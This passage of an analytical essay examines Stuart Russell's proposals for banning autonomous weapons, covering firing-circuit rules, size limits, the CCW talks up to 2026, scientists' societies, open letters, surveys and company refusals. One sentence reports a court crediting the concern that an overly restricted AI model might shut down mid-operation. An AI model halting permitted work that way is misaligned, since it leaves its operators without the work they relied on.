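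His proposal therefore depends mostly on the second measure, a rule about how remotely piloted weapons are built. The onboard computer could stabilise the aircraft and perhaps navigate, but it would have no physical connection to the firing circuit, which only a signal from a remote human could trigger. This would address the danger Burt had pointed out, that a software update could turn a legal drone into an autonomous one.

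The separation makes sense for a drone that drops a grenade. It is less secure for one that explodes on impact, because a computer that steers an armed drone into someone has carried out the attack without touching the firing circuit. The rule would also have to cover arming, so that the explosive stayed safe until a person armed it at the last moment, which is when jamming cuts the link. The rule could work for a fibre-optic drone, which is hard to jam. The war has therefore produced at least one weapon compatible with Russell's design, though its cable can't reach a city hundreds of kilometres away.

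Russell also wanted inspectors to compare the number of weapons with the number of control stations and trained pilots. This works better for reusable aircraft, because one pilot can use up hundreds of disposable drones. A large stockpile of such drones with few control stations is therefore only weak evidence that they are autonomous.

His third suggestion was to start talking about verification before anyone commits to a treaty. Scientists, mainly American and Russian, discussed how to verify a nuclear test ban for two decades before the treaty of 1996. He also cited New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. On 21 February 2023, the day *Nature* published Russell's comment, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START.

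### The limited ban

Russell thought a size limit would be better than nothing. As he described it in his 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, it would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. After a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body, Russian diplomats feared an arms race and convened a group of states, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell thinks the ban still holds, at least approximately.

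Russell objected that a size limit would concede the principle, and he expected a black market in the weapons it forbade. He also thought it would lack the moral simplicity he admired in the chemical weapons ban. That ban forbids armies to use irritant chemicals in war, even though police in many countries may use them at home.

The war makes it harder to decide where to set the weight limit. Russell's imagined weapon carries three grams of explosive. A ban on armed drones with a total weight under 400 grams would cover it but not the typical FPV drone in Ukraine, which weighs well over a kilogram when armed. States might agree to that fairly easily because none would be giving up a weapon it relies on. A limit high enough to cover the drones used at the front would matter far more now, but either army would find it far harder to accept.

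*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, instead proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and scale of use. The proposal keeps the principle that Russell didn't want to give up, though a drone programmed to attack lorries will also kill their drivers.

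### Objections to a ban in wartime

An invaded country can reasonably ask why it should give up a weapon that still works when its enemy is jamming everything else. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, treats this as a choice between survival and ethics. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that the same incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

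Russell replies that the advantage cancels out once both sides have the weapons. The attacks on Kyiv support him, since Ukraine now has to defend its capital against the kind of drone it might want for itself. But his reply justifies only a ban that binds both countries. If Russia kept its autonomous drones, Ukraine would be worse off if it gave them up, and doing so would be "military suicide" by the standard Russell used to criticize British policy.

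So the case for a wartime ban depends on whether rivals would comply. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses the war to argue that they wouldn't. It claims that years of weapons talks had no effect once the competition became a matter of survival, and that if governance fails for remotely piloted drones, which are easy to observe, it will fail more decisively for autonomous ones. But governments had never agreed to ban remotely piloted drones, so the war did not test whether they would keep to such a ban, which weakens the inference.

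Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, pointed out in Scientific American that before inspectors arrive, an army can remove the few lines of code that let a machine decide to attack, and then put them back afterwards. He suggested that inspectors might have to examine weapons after use, since armies will shoot some down and capture others. Ukrainian investigators did roughly this with the Russian wreckage in 2026. Such examinations can expose a violation, but only after an attack, and Ukraine, as a party to the war, is not a neutral inspector.

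In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a response to Russell's 2022 essay, Robert Trager drew a different conclusion from the major powers' reluctance. He suggests non-proliferation, because these states will not agree to stop developing a militarily important technology but might still keep it from others. Russell's customer checks would suit that policy well, but Russell expects these weapons to become as cheap as a landmine, about £6, and it is hard to keep restricting who can buy something at that price.

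Russell's complaint in The Hague that people apply ethics to how a weapon is used, and never to whether it should exist, underlies these disputes. The complaint is a fair criticism of the voluntary declaration on military AI that the United States announced there. He told the Lords that almost all the declaration's requirements would "apply equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches". His complaint is harder to apply to a drone that differs from a legal one only in its software. Biological weapons, which he uses as a comparison, are distinct things that a state can decide not to make. The drone's aircraft, camera and explosive will exist whatever governments decide, and the decision is about one function. Russell's separate firing circuit also matters here because it would make the banned drone physically different from the legal one.

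### From the 2026 deadline to "elaborate"

Governments that wanted a treaty kept pursuing one during the war. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The Future of Life Institute (2023) reported this as progress. That July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he wanted weapons that operate without human oversight banned by 2026.

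For 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group had the looser task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how the group's chair rewrote a draft after each round. In 2025 most states accepted his phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a successor to "meaningful human control", but they still disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan thought existing law already required such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance for obeying the law.

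Votes in the UN General Assembly looked more encouraging. In a February 2025 AFP interview carried by SpaceWar, Russell said there was a good chance that a majority there would support a resolution calling for a ban. That December, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, six voted against and seven abstained. But the resolution called only for the expert group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had supported the previous year's resolution, joined Russia in voting against. Bruun and her colleagues link the shift partly to the change of administration in Washington.

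Oleg Postnikov, a Russian foreign ministry official, explained his country's position shortly before the CCW Review Conference of November 2026. He called a total ban premature and existing humanitarian law sufficient, and said that states first had to agree on definitions because even "artificial intelligence" had no accepted meaning (Kitson, 2026, *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons*). The lack of agreed definitions is a poor reason to delay, because a weapon can select and attack people without AI, and the expert group had already produced a working description of autonomous weapons. The lawyer Bonnie Docherty told Scientific American that disarmament negotiators often settle the definition last.

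Postnikov, a Russian official, said the American position was stricter than his own and that Washington rejected any attempt to restrict or ban such weapons. But in the expert group, American delegates argued more narrowly that human control is not itself a legal requirement, and Washington has promoted voluntary guidelines instead. The Associated Press gives a simpler motive for both countries, which is that they want more freedom to develop the weapons.

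Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. According to Løvold, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By the last night, the majority had given up on a guaranteed protocol and offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

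States therefore agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028, without settling whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she granted that the glass might be half empty. Løvold, whose employer campaigns for a treaty, thinks that governments serious about one must now pursue it in another forum. Russell had expected the talks to move to the General Assembly, or outside the UN altogether, as happened with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Either move would avoid the Russian veto, but Russia would not have to join the treaty. The war has weakened even the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia.

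## What Russell asked of scientists and what they did

In the 2015 commentary, Russell wrote that AI and robotics researchers had to take a position through their professional societies. He wanted the societies to debate the weapons at scientific meetings, have ethics committees study the arguments, publish position papers and hold a vote of their members. "Doing nothing is a vote in favour of continued development and deployment," he wrote. He did not tell members which way to vote, so a society that endorsed the weapons after a proper debate would have done what he asked.

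### The professional societies

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had begun discussing AI weapons before Russell's 2015 commentary appeared. At its conference that January, Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch asked AAAI for a statement against fully autonomous weapons. He said there was no better way to live up to its charter, which promotes the "responsible use" of AI (Goose, 2015, *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*).

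That December the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer science, printed a debate between Goose and the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Its editor, Vardi, wrote in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he was pessimistic about both positions. He doubted that AI could escape military use when the internet had grown out of a Pentagon-funded network, and he expected weapon designers to treat the protection of civilians as a minor goal at best. He was pleased that computing researchers were publicly confronting such a serious issue, as far as he knew for the first time, though the same magazine had published David Parnas's case against the software for Ronald Reagan's missile shield in 1985, after Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel over it.

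The ACM's US policy committee returned to the subject with a webinar in April 2024. ACM's *Death by Algorithm* (2024) announced a panel that included a retired air force general, a former army lawyer and Arkin, but nobody from the campaign for a ban.

Russell got the debates he asked for, as well as papers in the ACM's magazine, though these gave only their writers' own views. One reader, Østvold, thought the ACM already had an answer in its code of ethics, which tells members to "avoid harm to others". Østvold's letter to the magazine asked members to consider whether they should work on autonomous weapons "or even on any kind of weapon". As the last phrase shows, the code is too broad to settle Russell's question. If it rules out autonomous weapons simply because they cause harm, it also rules out the remotely piloted drones that he leaves alone.

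The ethics committees and votes proved harder to get. In his 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell reported that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), with 400,000 members, was developing a policy position, and that he was starting to assemble a task force for the ACM. He repeated his plans for debates, ethics committees and position papers, but no longer mentioned votes. In February 2023 he told Zeta Alpha that there would be serious discussions "fairly soon" about whether the societies would declare a policy.

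There is still no sign that the AAAI, the ACM or the IEEE has asked its members to vote on the question or adopted a position for or against a ban. A members' vote would not be the normal route at the IEEE, because its Board of Directors approves position statements on the members' behalf, according to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026).

### The open letter and the British reply

Russell collected signatures for an open letter dated 28 July 2015. The letter was his idea, according to an NPR report carried by GBH (2015), and he and the AI researcher Toby Walsh presented it at a conference in Buenos Aires. The text reproduced by Stop Killer Robots (2015) repeats the 2015 commentary's forecast that AI weapons were "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades".

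The letter left out the commentary's discussion of the law of war and warned of an arms race instead. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials. They also wrote that most AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building weapons, and Russell told NPR that robots hunting people could cause a backlash against AI research in general. The commentary had asked scientists to decide, but the letter asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", without defining "offensive" or "meaningful".

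*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories on 29 July. Stop Killer Robots later published a count of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. Russell's 2022 essay gave totals of 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. In The Hague he said tens of thousands of researchers had signed, but by his own figures only about one signatory in seven was an AI researcher.

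An open letter doesn't count the people who read it and declined to sign, so it can't replace a vote. The names are more informative than the totals. Fourteen current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations had signed by the second day, as individuals and not on behalf of their organisations. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also signed.

Russell says that a smaller group of leading scientists also wrote to President Obama and to David Cameron, the British prime minister. In 2016, the British defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told AI researchers that a ban was premature and disputed their forecast. Russell quoted him to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee as saying that fully autonomous systems were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all".

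Fallon and the researchers disagreed less about technology than it appears. Fallon may well have been right by his ministry's narrow definition of "autonomous". But according to Russell, the same ministry had said that some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some scenarios. The researchers were asking about these simpler weapons, which Fallon's reply did not address.

In August 2017, the founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies from 26 countries called on the UN to ban autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) agree that nobody should let a machine decide to take a human life. The pledge had 5,218 signatures by August 2026.

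### Physicists, chemists and biologists

Russell argued that AI researchers should take a position on AI weapons, as physicists had on nuclear weapons, chemists on chemical weapons and biologists on biological ones. His best example is the letter that American biologists and chemists sent to President Johnson in 1966, three years before the United States renounced biological weapons.

The letter did not achieve this by itself. Johnson did not renounce the weapons, but Nixon did after Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped organise the letter, made the case to Henry Kissinger, his former Harvard colleague and Nixon's national security adviser. The American biologists' stand did not restrain Soviet biologists, thousands of whom worked on a secret weapons programme after their government signed the 1972 treaty.

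The chemists' record is more mixed than Russell's comparison suggests. When governments agreed in 1925 to ban the use of poison gas in war, the American Chemical Society lobbied against ratification, and the United States did not ratify the agreement until 1975. Russell could fairly say in 2023 that the major chemical societies support the ban on chemical weapons, but American chemists took decades to support it. When a profession takes a position, it may be the opposite of the one Russell wants.

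Russell also mentions doctors, whose professional rules forbid them to assist in executions. Medicine is a stronger model in one respect, since doctors need a licence to practise and can lose it. An engineer expelled from the ACM for building weapons could continue, because writing software doesn't require membership.

The larger difference is that AI researchers can withhold less from armies than chemists can. A chemist can refuse to make nerve agent that an army needs, but a researcher who publishes a better way of tracking pedestrians has already helped any army that reads the paper, whatever she thinks of weapons. Arkin (2015) told his colleagues that if their research was any good, "someone somewhere someday will put it to work in a military system", and that turning down a particular source of funding would not absolve them. Goose wanted to ban research only if it was explicitly meant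 for fully autonomous weapons or could serve no other purpose, which would not affect most AI research.

This weakens the comparison much more for academic researchers than for engineers. Engineers still have to make the camera, the software and the explosive work together, and they can refuse.

### Duty, refusal and other worries

In an interview in The Hague in 2023, Russell advised researchers in universities and industrial laboratories to get active in their local chapter of the IEEE, the ACM or the AAAI. He suggested they also talk to their political representatives, though he doubted that many representatives had thought about the subject. He told anyone who found AI weapons exciting to work on that a counterpart in another country was probably working on them too, and asked how they would feel if that counterpart's weapon came to their house to attack their family.

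An engineer who expects their counterpart on the other side to continue could draw the opposite conclusion and work harder. The appeal works best on people who already believe that both sides might stop.

Russell thinks AI researchers have "some obligation" to support defence work, and he didn't ask anyone to give it up. Arkin believes researchers have a responsibility to reduce civilian deaths in war, and that autonomous weapons might be a way to do it. If his colleagues declared that machines could never obey the law of war better than soldiers, even in narrow situations, he would take that to mean that AI in general is unattainable. This is a reasonable answer to people who think the machines will always make too many mistakes, but it doesn't address Russell's fear of what they could do once they work.

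Østvold had a simpler objection to Arkin. If the aim is to prevent atrocities, engineers could put automatic safeguards on weapons that people control, and no machine would need to choose a target.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in a 2024 paper, concede much of Arkin's case but are still worried. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. Even then, a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less political opposition when it starts a war, so wars may become more common, and better weapons increase this risk. They also fear that if AI talent and knowledge become military assets, governments may censor publications in their field and restrict collaboration with foreigners.

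They would prefer that nobody had developed the weapons, but write that the time to discuss a full ban "seems increasingly in the past". They therefore oppose restrictions on basic AI research and ask universities and companies to declare publicly how much military work they will accept. Unlike the votes Russell asked for, these declarations don't require a whole profession to agree, but they also let each institution set its limit wherever its funders like.

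### What researchers said they would do

Since the societies held no votes, the best substitute is a survey from the autumn of 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents each saw two of three military applications, picked at random. They rated how strongly they would support or oppose researchers working on each one in the country where the respondent worked or studied, on a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

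Fifty-eight percent of respondents strongly opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. Roughly 350 people would have seen the weapons question, so the margin of error would be about five percentage points if they were a random sample.

The researchers then asked respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation decided to do it. Three-quarters said they would avoid the work themselves, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% amounts to 31% of all respondents, which implies that about 74% opposed the work at least somewhat.

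Respondents committed themselves to nothing by giving these answers. "Resign or threaten to resign" also combines leaving a job with only threatening to leave. Respondents were more likely to work in universities than people who didn't answer the survey, so many of them would never have to make the choice. The question was about colleagues' work rather than a treaty, so the 58% doesn't measure support for a ban. The results do show that in 2019 these researchers distinguished, much as Russell did, between machines that kill by themselves and other military AI. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine may have changed their minds since.

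### What companies and their staff did

Refusing to cooperate had worked the year before the survey. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and KAIST soon promised not to work on lethal autonomous weapons. That same month, some 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer vision programme, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributed such successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power, because companies were competing for a small number of skilled people. He thought the campaign had put autonomous weapons on the international agenda but had not been enough to win a ban or stop military research.

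In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*.

Anthropic, another AI company, refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designations cost it billions of dollars in business. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

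Anthropic's refusal is the most costly by any AI company so far, but its stated reason differs from Russell's. The company says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This is the argument from error, which gets weaker as the models improve. The case also involves a government that can punish a company for agreeing with its staff, a party largely missing from Belfield's account of bargaining between staff and managers.

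Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported in October that the Google DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned in protest over the company's current military contracts. A day later the Israeli journalist וולמן (2026), in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*, wrote that a group of DeepMind staff had resigned over military sales and that others were leaving. They considered the oversight inadequate, and employees feared that speaking up would damage their careers.

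That fear is one reason to expect fewer resignations than the 2019 survey suggested. But the staff's objections are hard to compare with the survey, because the staff objected to military sales in general, including uses Russell accepts, while the survey's 31% figure concerned only lethal autonomous weapons.

Alex Turner, who also left DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, was disappointed in researchers outside the company as well. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes wanting to mobilise prominent scientists at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI while the Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic. Russell helped to found that association and is evidently the "Stuart" whom Turner spoke to there. Turner calls the association the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". Russell had made the same complaint about professional societies in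 2015, although a dispute over a company's contract differs from a vote on a ban, and Turner's account gives only one side of the story.
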